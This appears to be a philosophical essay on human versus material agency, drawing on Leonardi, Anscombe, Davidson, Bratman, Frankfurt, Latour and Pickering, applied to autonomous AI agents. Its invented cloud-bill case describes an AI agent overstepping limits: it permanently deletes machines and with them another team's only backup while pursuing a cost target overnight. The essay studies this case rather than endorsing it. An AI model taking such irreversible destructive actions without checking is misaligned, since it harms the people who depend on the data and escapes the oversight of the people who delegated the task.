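# Human agency and material agency in autonomous AI systems

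## What do "human agency" and "material agency" mean?

The terms "human agency" and "material agency" come from research on technology and organisations. Human agency is the capacity of people to form goals and act on them intentionally. Material agency is the capacity of a nonhuman thing, such as software, to do things without human intervention while it operates. Researchers use the two terms together to describe work to which both people and machines contribute. For instance, when engineers design a car with simulation software, the result depends partly on the engineers' goals and partly on what the software does after they start it.

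AI agents are hard to place in this scheme. They are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, often with little or no supervision. People build them and set their goals, but no person picks the individual steps, and a task may run for hours before anyone looks at it.

The word "agency" on its own is used more loosely. Vorhölter (2024), in *Agency*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept in anthropology, reports a broad definition: a capacity to act that society and culture shape. Anthropologists adopted the idea in the 1980s, when many of them shifted from studying stable social structures to studying what particular people were trying to do. Later writers extended it to spirits, works of art and robots, and some dropped the requirement of intention almost entirely. The word can therefore apply both to Sherpas who gradually change how foreign climbers run their expeditions and to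 a sleeping pill, which makes it of little help in distinguishing a person's contribution from a machine's.

Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, used narrower definitions in a 2011 paper on car engineers and their simulation software. He defines human agency as the ability to form and realise one's goals, and material agency as the capacity of nonhuman entities to act without human intervention. Material agency shows in what a technology does that its users cannot completely or directly control. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma (2012), in *Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design*, repeat the 2011 paper's view that both are capacities for action but differ in intention. (Philosophers disagree on whether anything can act without an intention.) Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma also see a practical benefit in using the two concepts together. Scholars had long argued over whether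 technology shapes organisations or organisations shape technology, and the argument becomes pointless if both consist of interlocking human and material agencies.

Leonardi's own examples of material agency are modest. One is a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. The programmer starts the compiler, but she does not choose the instructions it produces and usually never reads them.

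His other example is a finite element solver, which engineers use to predict how a part will bend or crumple. The engineer divides a digital model of the part into a mesh of small pieces. The solver calculates how far each corner of the mesh, or node, moves under load, then turns the result into a three-dimensional animation. In the simplest case the calculation has the form *Ku = f*, where *f* stands for the forces on the part, *K* for its stiffness and *u* for the unknown movements of the nodes. The engineer supplies *f* and *K* by specifying the part's shape, material and loads, but *u* comes from the calculation. The animation may show something she did not want, such as a door pillar folding inwards, and she cannot change that result just by wanting a different one.

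### Why software counts as "material"

Researchers on organisations can call software such as a compiler material without referring to the disk or chip that holds it. In *Digital Materiality?*, published a year before the paper on car engineers, Leonardi proposed two other senses of the word. In the first, a thing is material if it puts an idea into practice. For example, a policy that lets women vote makes material the idea that the sexes are equal. In the second, a thing is material if it is significant for explaining a situation, as material evidence is in court. A solver is material in both senses. It puts a theory of mechanics into a form that engineers can use, and an account of why they redesigned the door pillar would be incomplete without it.

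Even when software is called material in this way, what it can do depends on both its code and the accounts, permissions and machines around it, which people usually decide on. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma borrow an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, of a key that opens only one door. The power to open the door is real but isn't in the metal, because the key would keep its shape and lose the power if the door were taken away. The key also depends on a community in which people know what keys and doors are for. The sociologist Steven Lukes uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for mistaking the carrier of a power for the power itself. His example is the United States in Vietnam, which had superior arms and did not prevail. Similarly, a program may contain a working command for deleting files, but it can delete nothing if nobody has given it access to any.

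Even so, users do not have full control over the technology. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma mention the large planning systems that firms use to run their accounts and stock. The structure of such a system does not depend from moment to moment on the clerk who uses it. To some extent it is external to her, and it allows some ways of working and prevents others.

### Two senses of "on its own"

The phrase "apart from human intervention" can mean two things, and Leonardi's examples fit only the first. The first is independence while running, which means that no person supplies the steps between start and finish. For example, an engineer who starts a solver and leaves does not intervene in the calculation. The second is independence of origin, a far stronger condition, which requires that no person's work lie behind the thing, its design or the purpose it serves. A river in flood has both kinds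 of independence. A handsaw has neither, since people designed it and it cuts only while somebody pushes it. A compiler has only the first, since it runs without its user's help but programmers determined how it runs.

No artefact is independent of people in its origin, because an artefact is by definition something people made. Leonardi and Barley (2008) cite several information technology researchers who insist that technologies, although material, are products of negotiation and human agency.

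A claim that a machine "acted on its own" is incomplete until the speaker says which kind of independence they mean. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a pedestrian over and the manufacturer says that it acted on its own. If the manufacturer means that nobody was steering, investigators can check that against the robot's logs. If the manufacturer means that no human decision contributed to the collision, the claim is false, because people set the robot's top speed and chose its sensors. A listener who learns that nobody was steering may wrongly conclude that no human decision contributed.

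The definition of material agency given at the start is weak, since it requires only independence "while it operates". Some writers want a stronger notion. *Material Agency*, a paper in the philosophy of technology, describes a strong view based on parity, which holds that when a person and a technology are so coordinated that together they make up an activity, there is no difference in principle between their contributions. The compiler example does not commit anyone to this view, because one can grant that the compiler does the translating and still hold that the programmer's contribution is of a different kind.

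The fact that people made machines does not by itself show that machines cannot really act, because humans do not have full independence of origin either. Vorhölter recounts an old dispute in social theory between those who stress the human capacity for conscious, rational decision, like Max Weber, and those who stress how far society shapes individuals' choices, like Émile Durkheim. Parents, schools and a language nobody chose influence every goal a person forms. An argument against machine agency based on origins therefore has to explain how being programmed differs from being brought up. One possible difference is that parents do not write a specification for their child.

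### Agency and autonomy

Writers on AI often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, and which runs in the background all day doing large volumes of sums that no one checks, has low agency because it can do very little, but high autonomy. An agent that has a wide range of tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Because a developer can make a highly capable system ask permission before every action, the paper treats autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result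 of improvements in the system.

The distinction is useful, but two of their choices need care. First, they acknowledge in a footnote that some people would deny artificial agents any true intention, and say that they use the word broadly, for any impetus to action. That suits an essay about design, but it means that their statement that an AI agent "has agency" leaves open whether such a system has the intentions that human agency requires. Second, they allow the user to be either a person or another AI agent. If one agent hands a task to a second agent and approves each of its steps, the second agent has a closely involved user but may have no human involved at all. For questions about people and machines, the better measure is the extent to which a system runs without *human* involvement, which is what "operational autonomy" will mean from here on.

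Moral autonomy, in the tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to set one's own ends or laws. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) quotes Kant's definition, the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself". Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, contrasts this with usage in AI and robotics, where autonomy generally means operating independently of human guidance. This usage assumes that the system has a fixed goal against which to judge its actions. He remarks that this notion of autonomy is oddly weak from a philosopher's point of view. In an extended abstract of the same paper, he gives the example of assembly-line robots. They do delicate work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings, so the human guidance comes before the robots start.

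Calling a machine autonomous is also a different kind of claim from calling a person autonomous. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, find that engineers use the word descriptively, while its use for human beings is normative. For example, an engineer can time how long a robot vacuum cleaner runs without help. Calling a patient autonomous partly means that her doctors ought to respect her refusal of an operation.

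The University of Cape Town essay concludes that robots and AI systems should not be called autonomous. It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, whereas programming and external inputs determine what machines do, so machines are merely "independent". Its example is a care robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine but cannot consider whether reminding them is right. The essay raises a reasonable concern that people who call a machine autonomous may stop holding anyone responsible for it. But calling the machine "independent" does not solve this problem, because the word is open to the same two readings set out above and a manufacturer can use it just as well to avoid responsibility. The argument also relies on the idea of pre-programmed instructions, which fits a pill reminder better than a system whose steps nobody wrote down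 in advance.

Not everyone accepts that machines cannot have moral autonomy. Totschnig thinks a general AI might come to revise its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. According to him, the predominant view in the literature on AI's long-term prospects is that an artificial agent could not rationally change its final goal, because doing so would defeat that goal. He thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. His claim is only about what is possible, so it does not justify attributing moral autonomy to a system merely because it ran overnight without help.

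### An AI agent and a cloud bill

An AI agent in the current sense has four parts: a model, a goal, tools and a loop. The model is usually a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A user states the goal in ordinary words. The tools are software through which the model's output can have effects, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or the control panel of a company's computers. In the loop, the surrounding software gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, the model produces the next action, a tool carries it out, and the software adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or someone stops it. Feng and colleagues similarly define an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and takes actions within an environment. The loop distinguishes an agent from a compiler,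 which follows a procedure that a programmer fixed beforehand, because the agent's next step depends on the result of the last one.

The following case is invented but ordinary. A firm rents its computers from a cloud provider and pays for each machine by the hour. One evening a manager tells an AI agent to cut the firm's cloud bill by a fifth, and goes home. The agent can read the billing records, check how busy each machine is, and start machines or shut them down. Overnight it finds a group of machines that have been idle for weeks and shuts them down permanently, which on this provider's settings also erases their disks. By morning the bill is on course to fall by a fifth, but one of the erased disks held another team's only backup.

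Nobody intended that loss. The manager wanted a smaller bill and did not know that the backup existed. Nobody carried out the deletion either, in the sense of choosing the machine and giving the command, since everyone at the firm was asleep. The firm's incident report could avoid saying who did it by using the passive, which, as Vorhölter points out, lets a speaker report an attack without naming the attacker. But the other team will want to know who or what deleted their backup. Saying that the manager deleted it would attribute to her an act she neither chose nor knew about. Saying that the agent deleted it would match the logs, but the agent was working towards her goal with access that people at the firm had given it.

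## Does acting require an intention?

Whether the manager or the AI agent deleted the backup depends on what makes an event somebody's action. Philosophers have asked this mainly about people. A woman who trips on a rug moves but does not act, whereas she does act if she throws herself to the floor to amuse a child. The usual explanation is that in the second case she has an intention, a commitment to a goal or course of action that guides her conduct and that she can cite as a reason. The idea of human agency relies on this explanation. Some philosophers reject the explanation because spiders and even bacteria seem to act without forming such intentions.

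### The question "Why?"

Much of the modern debate goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe proposed that an act is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, where the question asks for a reason for acting rather than a cause. A man asked why he is filling a kettle can answer "to make tea", but if asked why he sneezed, he can only name a cause, such as pepper. The question does not apply if he says "I didn't know I was doing that". It does apply if he says "for no particular reason", so idle doodling still counts as intentional.

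The answers often form a chain. In *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's ideas to AI tools, starting with a man sketching a robot in pencil. He is moving his hand to draw a robot, and he is drawing a robot to express his enthusiasm for people working with AI. Each answer gives a wider description of the same activity.

Anscombe also held that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself. In her example, which Thompson (1998) retells in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the shopper's list does not match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his own list. A person's knowledge of her own intentional action is like the shopper's list,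 because a mismatch can mean that she made a mistake in what she did.

### Reasons as causes

Anscombe denied that an intention is a cause of the act that carries it out. Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes, in papers he later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to Davidson, a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action has that property. For instance, a woman flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so.

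A person can have such a reason and perform the action without acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, yet do it only because a friend asked him to. Davidson's explanation is that a person acts for a reason only when the attitude and the belief cause the action.

He also held that an action is intentional only under a description. When the woman flips the switch, she turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that she is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. She flipped the switch intentionally, but she did not intentionally alert the prowler. On this view, a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose a man means to spill a cup of tea, but the cup contains coffee. Spilling the coffee is his action, because he intentionally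 spilled what was in the cup. If somebody jogs his hand, the spill is not his action, because he did not intentionally spill anything.

Davidson's test also weakens the link Anscombe saw between acting and knowing. A man writing on a thick pad may be intentionally making ten carbon copies without knowing it, since he cannot tell whether the pressure reaches the bottom sheet. Davidson requires only that he know what he is doing under some description, such as trying to make ten copies.

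Davidson himself pointed out a well-known difficulty with the causal theory. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. They cause him to let go, and they would have given him a reason to do so, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this problem causal deviance. For an action to be intentional, the attitude and the belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right way is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some philosophers consider the problem hopeless, while others hope to solve it by requiring that the agent guide the movement while it happens.

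### Intentions as plans

Davidson's early account does not explain how someone can intend to do something she has not begun. For example, a critic who has not yet opened a book may intend to review it. Michael Bratman built a theory around such cases in the 1980s. He regards an intention as a commitment within a plan. The plan is usually partial, settling an end but leaving many of the details for later.

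Suppose a woman forms the intention on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday. In Bratman's theory, her intention has three roles. It poses problems of means, because she has to work out how to get a ticket and reach the airport. It rules out options, because she cannot consistently also plan to have dinner at home on Friday. And it controls her conduct, so on Friday she goes to the airport unless she has reconsidered. A desire need not do any of this. She can want both the trip and the dinner without being inconsistent.

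Bratman argues that such commitments are useful because people often have no time to deliberate when they need to act, and because they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. The theory fits planned actions better than spontaneous ones. For example, someone who catches a ball thrown without warning has not planned to catch it. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to Bratman, is to accept that a person can do something intentionally without having an intention to do it.

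### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg noticed in the 1960s that people can describe the same act more narrowly or more widely, depending on how many of its results they include. He called this the accordion effect. If a man slams a door and the noise wakes a baby, one can say that he slammed the door and that this woke the baby, or simply that he woke the baby. The wider description is true even though he did not mean to wake anyone. Similarly, the woman in Davidson's example alerted the prowler, but not intentionally.

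A result is less easily described as part of a person's act when it depends on someone else's decision. If a man persuades his sister to sell her house, he has not sold her house. But if he sets a trap and it catches a mouse while he sleeps, he has caught a mouse. So whether people can describe a machine's output as its user's act depends partly on whether the machine is more like the trap or the sister.

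### Agency without intention

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that intention cannot be what distinguishes actions from mere happenings. A spider walking across a table is doing something, but it is not doing anything if a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs his reasoning. The difference between the two cases is the same as that between a person raising her arm and someone else lifting it. Spiders do not deliberate or have intentions, so intention cannot explain the difference for them. Since the difference is the same for people, intention cannot explain it for people either.

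A critic could argue that spiders have intentions. *Mind and Reality*, another set of lecture notes, raises this possibility by citing research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours during which they lose sight of their prey, which looks a little like following a plan. A critic could also deny that the difference is the same in both species, and say that people act in a richer sense than spiders do. That reply is more persuasive, but it concedes part of Frankfurt's point, because it implies that spiders act in a simpler sense that something other than intention has to explain.

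Frankfurt's own explanation is that a creature acts when its movements are under its guidance, meaning it can correct them if something interferes. He distinguishes this from self-correcting processes inside the creature. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen for a purpose, but a mechanism in her body makes the adjustment and she does not. Guidance does not require constant effort. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene. Guidance also helps explain the climber's case, since fear loosened his grip and he did not guide the movement.

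Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set out a minimal account of agency that does not mention intention and that even bacteria can satisfy. They give three conditions:

- Individuality: the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing and repairing its own membrane. A gas in a container fails, because the container sets its limits.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten fails while its mother is warming it, because the mother is the active one.
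- Normativity: the system must regulate the interaction according to a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A person's tremor from Parkinson's disease fails, because no such norm directs the movement.

The asymmetry condition is hard to state because a system and its environment physically influence each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of the environment. The rate at which each changes depends on both: *dS/dt = F(S, E)* and *dE/dt = G(S, E)*. These equations hold under a set of background conditions, *Q*. An agent can at times change some of those conditions by changing its own state. A diver on a cliff tenses her legs and jumps, and gravity then governs her movement instead of the solid ground. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in almost the same way, but only the diver brought about the change in conditions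 herself.

Barandiaran and colleagues combine the three conditions and define an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain it. By this definition, a bacterium that swims towards food is an agent. They consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, because other processes, such as social habits, might sustain themselves in a similar way.

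### A thermostat, a spider and a person

These theories give the following results for a simple thermostat, a walking spider and a person raising her arm to hail a taxi.

| Standard for agency | Thermostat | Spider | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can give a reason and knows without observation what it is doing | No | No | Yes |
| Acts because of a belief and a desire | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Has commitments that belong to a plan | No | Doubtful | Yes |
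| Guides its own movements | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Regulates its surroundings to sustain itself | No | Yes | Yes |

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. Only a cause explains why the heating came on. Davidson regards a creature as rational to the extent that its movements fit into a pattern with thoughts and desires, and one switch that opens and closes is too little to show such a pattern. The temperature setting has one of the roles that Bratman gives to an intention, because it controls what the thermostat does. But the thermostat neither looks for ways to warm the room nor rejects options that conflict with its setting.

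Frankfurt's standard is harder to apply. The thermostat corrects for an open window much as a pupil corrects for fading light. The pupil's mechanism can be separated from the person, but a thermostat is little more than its mechanism, so it is unclear whether anything is there to do the guiding. The minimal account more clearly rules out the thermostat as an agent, because it does not build or repair itself, and a freezing room is a failure only by the standards of the people in the house.

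Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning, that a system can have to different degrees. They would therefore object to a simple yes or no. A motion-activated light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has a few, and they see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent. The vacuum cleaner would not meet the conditions in *Defining Agency*, because its designers chose its goal and its survival does not depend on clean floors. The disagreement is about whether an agent's goals have to be its own, and comparing the vacuum cleaner's abilities with a spider's will not settle it.

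Anscombe's position on animals is less strict than the table suggests. She accepted that an animal can have an intention without being able to express it, as when a cat stalks a bird. The form of agency she identifies with the question "Why?" involves giving reasons, and a spider cannot give any. People meet the five standards only some of the time. If a tremor lifts the woman's arm while she waits for the taxi, the movement is not her action under any of them.

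### What does a delegator intend?

The manager who told an AI agent to cut the cloud bill by a fifth specified the goal but not the means. Chai and Railton point out that AI agents let people do this, which helps when specifying every step in advance would be difficult or impossible. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and lets the car choose the route. But did the manager intentionally do what the agent chose to do?

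Bratman's three roles suggest that she did not intend to erase the disk with the backup on it. If she had, she would have had to work out how to erase it, would have ruled out any plan that required the disk, and would have tried again if the first attempt had failed. She did none of these things and was not disposed to do them. She intended to have the agent reduce the bill. Her plan for this was partial, and she left the missing part to the agent.

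Davidson's work could support the opposite answer. He says that a man who raises his arm intends to do with his body "whatever is needed" to make it go up. The man may not know that his shoulder muscles exist, but contracting them is still intentional under the description "whatever is needed." By analogy, the manager might have intended whatever was needed to cut the bill, and so have intentionally erased the disks.

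The analogy fails for two reasons. First, the muscle contractions are part of the man's own movement, whereas the manager's movements ended when she finished typing her instruction, and everything after that was a consequence. Second, the erasure was unnecessary, since the agent could have moved the firm to cheaper machines or copied the disks before deleting them. An indefinitely large number of actions would have satisfied the manager's want, as Davidson notes about wants in general.

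The manager might still have intended whatever the agent picked. Many people who delegate do seem to have this kind of attitude, but it makes what happens intentional only under that broad description. In Davidson's example, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though Polonius is that man. Similarly, the manager may have intentionally let the agent shut down whatever it picked, but she did not intentionally destroy the only backup, which was among the things it picked.

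Leaving the means open also makes causal deviance harder to detect. If a woman plans to cut the bill by switching off two specific machines, but it falls because her clumsy typing locks the firm out of its account, it clearly has not fallen the way she planned. But if her whole plan is that the agent will find a way, almost anything the agent does fits the plan, and she can say she cut the bill intentionally even though she could not have described any of the steps.

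Zhang and Varshney conclude that an AI drawing tool reduces their sketcher's practical knowledge, which is Anscombe's term for knowing what one is doing, and why, without observation. He uses the tool to draw the robot's arm, and when someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the AI rendered it, whereas he could have explained the way watercolour runs on wet paper by referring to his technique. The manager is likewise in the position of the detective rather than the shopper, because in the morning she has to read the agent's logs to find out which machines it shut down.

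But the loss depends on how the action is described. The sketcher knows without observation that he is having a tool draw an arm, and he can say why. He cannot say why the arm is shaded as it is, so in Anscombe's terms the shading was never his intentional action. A homeowner who hires a builder is equally unable to say why a pipe runs behind the bath.

Zhang and Varshney reply that human collaborators are different, because one can pass the question on to them. A sailor who hauls a rope in a storm may not know the plan, but can rely on the captain, who does. They call this "epistemic deferment" and argue that nobody can defer to an AI tool in this way, because it is not conscious and cannot take part in giving reasons. They assert this more than they prove it, and they list finding stronger grounds as future work. Their example also makes the tool's choices look more mysterious than they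 sometimes are. If the manager asks why the agent shut down a certain machine, the logs show that the machine had been idle for weeks, which is an intelligible answer. Whether this is the agent's reason, or only a fact that a person can use to explain its output, depends on what kind of agency the system has.

The answer changes if the manager knows what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern. He realises that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he does not want to harm them. If the manager had seen a warning that the disks held the only backup and had let the agent continue, she would be in the same position. If she had watched the agent work, ready to stop it, she could have been guiding the process without touching anything, like the driver of the coasting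 car. In the actual case she was asleep and did not know about the backup. If the agent is more like a trap than a sister, the accordion effect may still allow the other team to say that she erased the backup, but not that she did so intentionally. Whether they can blame her is a separate question.

### Separate standards

Philosophers sometimes arrange these forms of agency in levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action starts with involuntary behaviour, continues through purposeful activity such as the spider's, and ends with the actions of people who are conscious of what they are doing and why. The levels work well for animals, because an animal that can explain its actions can also guide its movements and keep itself alive, but they may not work for everything. A bacterium sustains itself but has no plans. A machine could in principle search for means and reject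 conflicting options without sustaining itself. It would rank above the spider by Bratman's standard and below it by Barandiaran and his colleagues' standard.

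## Can things without intentions act?

An automatic door-closer has no plans, cannot give reasons and does not maintain itself, so it does not act by most of the standards that philosophers apply to people and to animals such as spiders. In the 1980s, however, some sociologists of science began to describe such devices as actors, and the idea of material agency developed in the dispute that followed.

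### Symmetry

Sociologists who studied scientific controversies already had a principle of symmetry, which was to explain both sides' beliefs in the same terms, whichever side later turned out to be right. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) thought his colleagues had applied it only to nature. They treated scientific claims as uncertain, yet they explained how controversies ended by pointing to social classes, interests or norms, which sociologists dispute just as much. He proposed a "generalised symmetry", in which an observer can choose any vocabulary but must use the same one for the technical and social sides of a case.

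Callon's own case concerned the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany, where the catch was falling. Three French researchers had visited Japan and seen scallop larvae attach themselves to collectors in the sea, where they could grow safe from predators. A conference in Brest discussed the technique in 1972, but nobody knew whether larvae of the French species would attach themselves. The plan also depended on the fishermen's support and other scientists' interest. Callon describes the larvae, the fishermen and the scientists in the same vocabulary, as parties the researchers had to recruit. The project failed. As Taylor (2005) retells the story, fishermen dredged up thousands of the scallops on Christmas Eve 1976.

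Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed this method into actor-network theory. Its central term, "actant", comes from the study of stories, where it means whatever fills a role in the plot. In a fairy tale, a magic sword can fill the same role as a loyal friend. In actor-network theory, an actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action.

Latour (1992) illustrates the idea in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* with the door of a building in Paris. To find out what a thing does, he suggests imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were not there. Without hinges, a visitor would have to break through the wall and rebuild it, whereas with them she only has to push the door. But visitors forget to close the door, and in February the heat escapes. The building could employ a porter, who costs money and may fall asleep on the job. A strong spring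 closes the door every time but slams it. A hydraulic closer is gentler, because it takes a little energy from each person who opens the door, stores it in a piston and releases it slowly.

Latour calls these transfers of work "delegation". He uses the word broadly, since a spring has no discretion over how it shuts a door. He borrows Madeleine Akrich's term "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on people in return. People have to walk through a spring-loaded door quickly and keep their distance from the person in front. Regular visitors learn to do this, but strangers who don't know the door can get bloody noses.

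The introductory note to a reprint of Latour's essay makes clear that actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think as people do or decide how they will act. Readers can easily conclude that Latour thinks doors have minds, because he often writes as though the closer were a butler. Symmetry is a rule of description. An observer who follows it lists the porter and the closer together and compares what they contribute before deciding whether the differences between them matter. Similarly, a historian can list a general's mistakes and heavy rain among the reasons for a defeat without claiming that the rain had intentions.

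For the backup that disappeared overnight, the list would include the manager, the AI agent, the cloud provider's setting that erases the disks of deleted machines, and the team that kept only one copy. The backup would have survived if the setting had been different, but an investigator who looked only for a person at fault might never check the setting. The list does not rank its entries, so it does not establish who is to blame.

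### Collins and Yearley's dilemma

*Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) defended the older view that sociologists should attribute agency only to people. *The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993) presents this argument as a dilemma. A sociologist can study scientists' accounts of what things do, but people produce those accounts, so she is still studying people. Or she can take seriously what the things themselves do. But scientists have the instruments and training to find that out and she doesn't, so she has to repeat what they tell her and surrender her authority to them.

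Callon's study of scallops shows the difficulty. He can describe the researchers by writing that they reported larvae on the collectors, but to write that the larvae attached themselves, he has to rely on the researchers for his biology.

Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answered the charge that they had brought back naturalism and technical determinism. These are roughly the views that nature settles scientific disputes and that technology determines how society develops. They denied that a sociologist must either defer to scientists or reduce everything to scientists' beliefs. As Pickering understands it, their answer comes from semiotics, the study of signs. In texts, agents appear, fade and change places, and a thing can pass from human construction to real entity and back. For instance, a hormone might enter the scientific literature as one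 laboratory's guess and later become a substance that other laboratories buy in bottles. The sociologist can avoid both options by following these changes without deciding at the start what the hormone really is.

Pickering calls this ingenious, though he admits he is not confident that he has understood it. He objects that it leads back to texts. Material agency had attracted him because it drew attention to what instruments and substances do, rather than what scientists write about them. He also objects that exact symmetry between people and things leaves out intentions, and he cannot make sense of scientific work without the intentions of scientists. Finally, he doubts that anyone can maintain the symmetry, because even if people and instruments write texts jointly, only people read them.

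### Pickering and the bubble chamber

Pickering's way out of the dilemma relies on timing. Nobody knows in advance what a new machine will do, so while the work is going on, the scientist is in no better position than the sociologist. The sociologist can record what the scientists tried, what happened and what they tried next, without using the explanation they arrived at later. Pickering calls an obstacle on the way to a goal a "resistance" and the response to it an "accommodation". He calls the back-and-forth between them the "mangle", after the old device for squeezing water out of washing, because what goes in comes out unpredictably changed. He concedes that the metaphor is imperfect, since a real mangle doesn't turn clothes into something else.

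His main case is the work of Donald Glaser, a physicist at the University of Michigan in the early 1950s. Physicists had recently discovered "strange particles" in cosmic rays using cloud chambers, which are tanks of vapour under pressure. When the pressure drops, droplets form along the paths of charged particles, and a camera records these tracks. Strange particles turned up very rarely. For a beam of a given intensity, the number of events is proportional to the mass of the target, so Glaser wanted a detector filled with something denser than vapour.

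He tried a range of liquids and solids, but none produced a track. Each failure was a resistance, and each time his accommodation was to try another technique. In 1952 he built a device that worked, the bubble chamber. It held liquid under pressure, hot enough to boil when the pressure fell, and bubbles formed along the particles' paths. The first bubble chambers were about an inch across.

Glaser wanted to use his bubble chamber to detect cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable moments. Physicists working with cloud chambers had solved this problem with a small electronic detector that triggered the chamber when a ray passed through. When Glaser wired his bubble chamber to such a trigger, no tracks appeared. He tried several other triggers, including one that responded to the faint sound of the liquid starting to boil, and they all failed. He reasoned that the tracks vanished before the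 chamber had time to expand. He then changed his goal and took the chamber to particle accelerators, where particles arrive in bunches at known times.

For this Glaser needed a much larger target. Luis Alvarez at Berkeley chose liquid hydrogen. Because hydrogen has a low density, his chamber had to be large, eventually 72 inches long, and the project needed $2.5 million and a hierarchy of physicists and engineers. Glaser disliked working in such an organisation, so he chose liquid xenon, which is dense enough to use in a far smaller chamber. At first the xenon chamber produced no tracks. Colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding ethylene, which made tracks appear, and by 1956 Glaser was running experiments. The ethylene's success led physicists to reconsider how bubbles form and to abandon the theory Glaser had relied on from the beginning.

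Pickering counts the chamber's performance as material agency because no person produced it. Physicists built and operated the chamber, but they did not decide whether tracks appeared or in what pattern. He accepts calling the chamber either an agent or a trap that captures the particles' agency. He also calls this agency "emergent", meaning that nothing identifiable at the outset determined which arrangements would work.

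A sceptic might reply that xenon always needed ethylene and Glaser merely found this out, so only his knowledge emerged. Pickering partly allows for this in a footnote, where he limits his claim to the work of building new things and leaves open whether material agency is emergent in itself. Some machines, such as cars and televisions, do the same thing day after day, while others become reliable only after long adjustment. He cites Ludwik Fleck's history of the Wassermann test for syphilis, which at first gave positive results in barely 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases and, after many researchers had refined it, in 70 to 90 per cent.

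In this account, material agency does not drive events by itself, because a tank of xenon without tracks is a resistance only for somebody who wants tracks. Glaser's goals also changed along the way. He modelled his first aim on the cloud chamber and gave up on cosmic rays when the triggers failed. He started with one graduate student and $2,000, and ended up with a team that cost about $25,000 in salaries and a similar amount in equipment and supplies. In 1960 he joined the large group at Berkeley, and soon afterwards left physics for molecular biology.

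But only Glaser had goals. Pickering argues that people imagine states of affairs that do not yet exist and then try to bring them about, and he sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA do the same. The historians Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin told him that he should therefore not speak of material agency at all, because agency and intention belong together. Pickering replied partly by pointing out that in 1841 William Whewell wrote that various "agencies" could do the same work, and listed men, horses, wind and steam. This shows that the word has long had a use that does not require intention, but not that a man and a steam engine have anything important in common.

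### Degrees of agency

The anthropologist Alfred Gell proposed in *Art and Agency* (1998) that things have secondary agency. Primary agents are beings with intentions, and secondary agents are the artefacts through which they spread their agency to other places and times. His examples include the landmines laid by Pol Pot's soldiers in Cambodia, which may explode long after the soldiers have gone. A mine has no will and is not morally responsible, but Gell considers it important to the soldier's agency, because without such weapons the soldier would not be the kind of agent he is.

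Gell's idea fits the landmine because the soldier wanted the explosion. It fits the xenon chamber less well because neither Glaser nor anyone else intended the chamber to fail to produce tracks.

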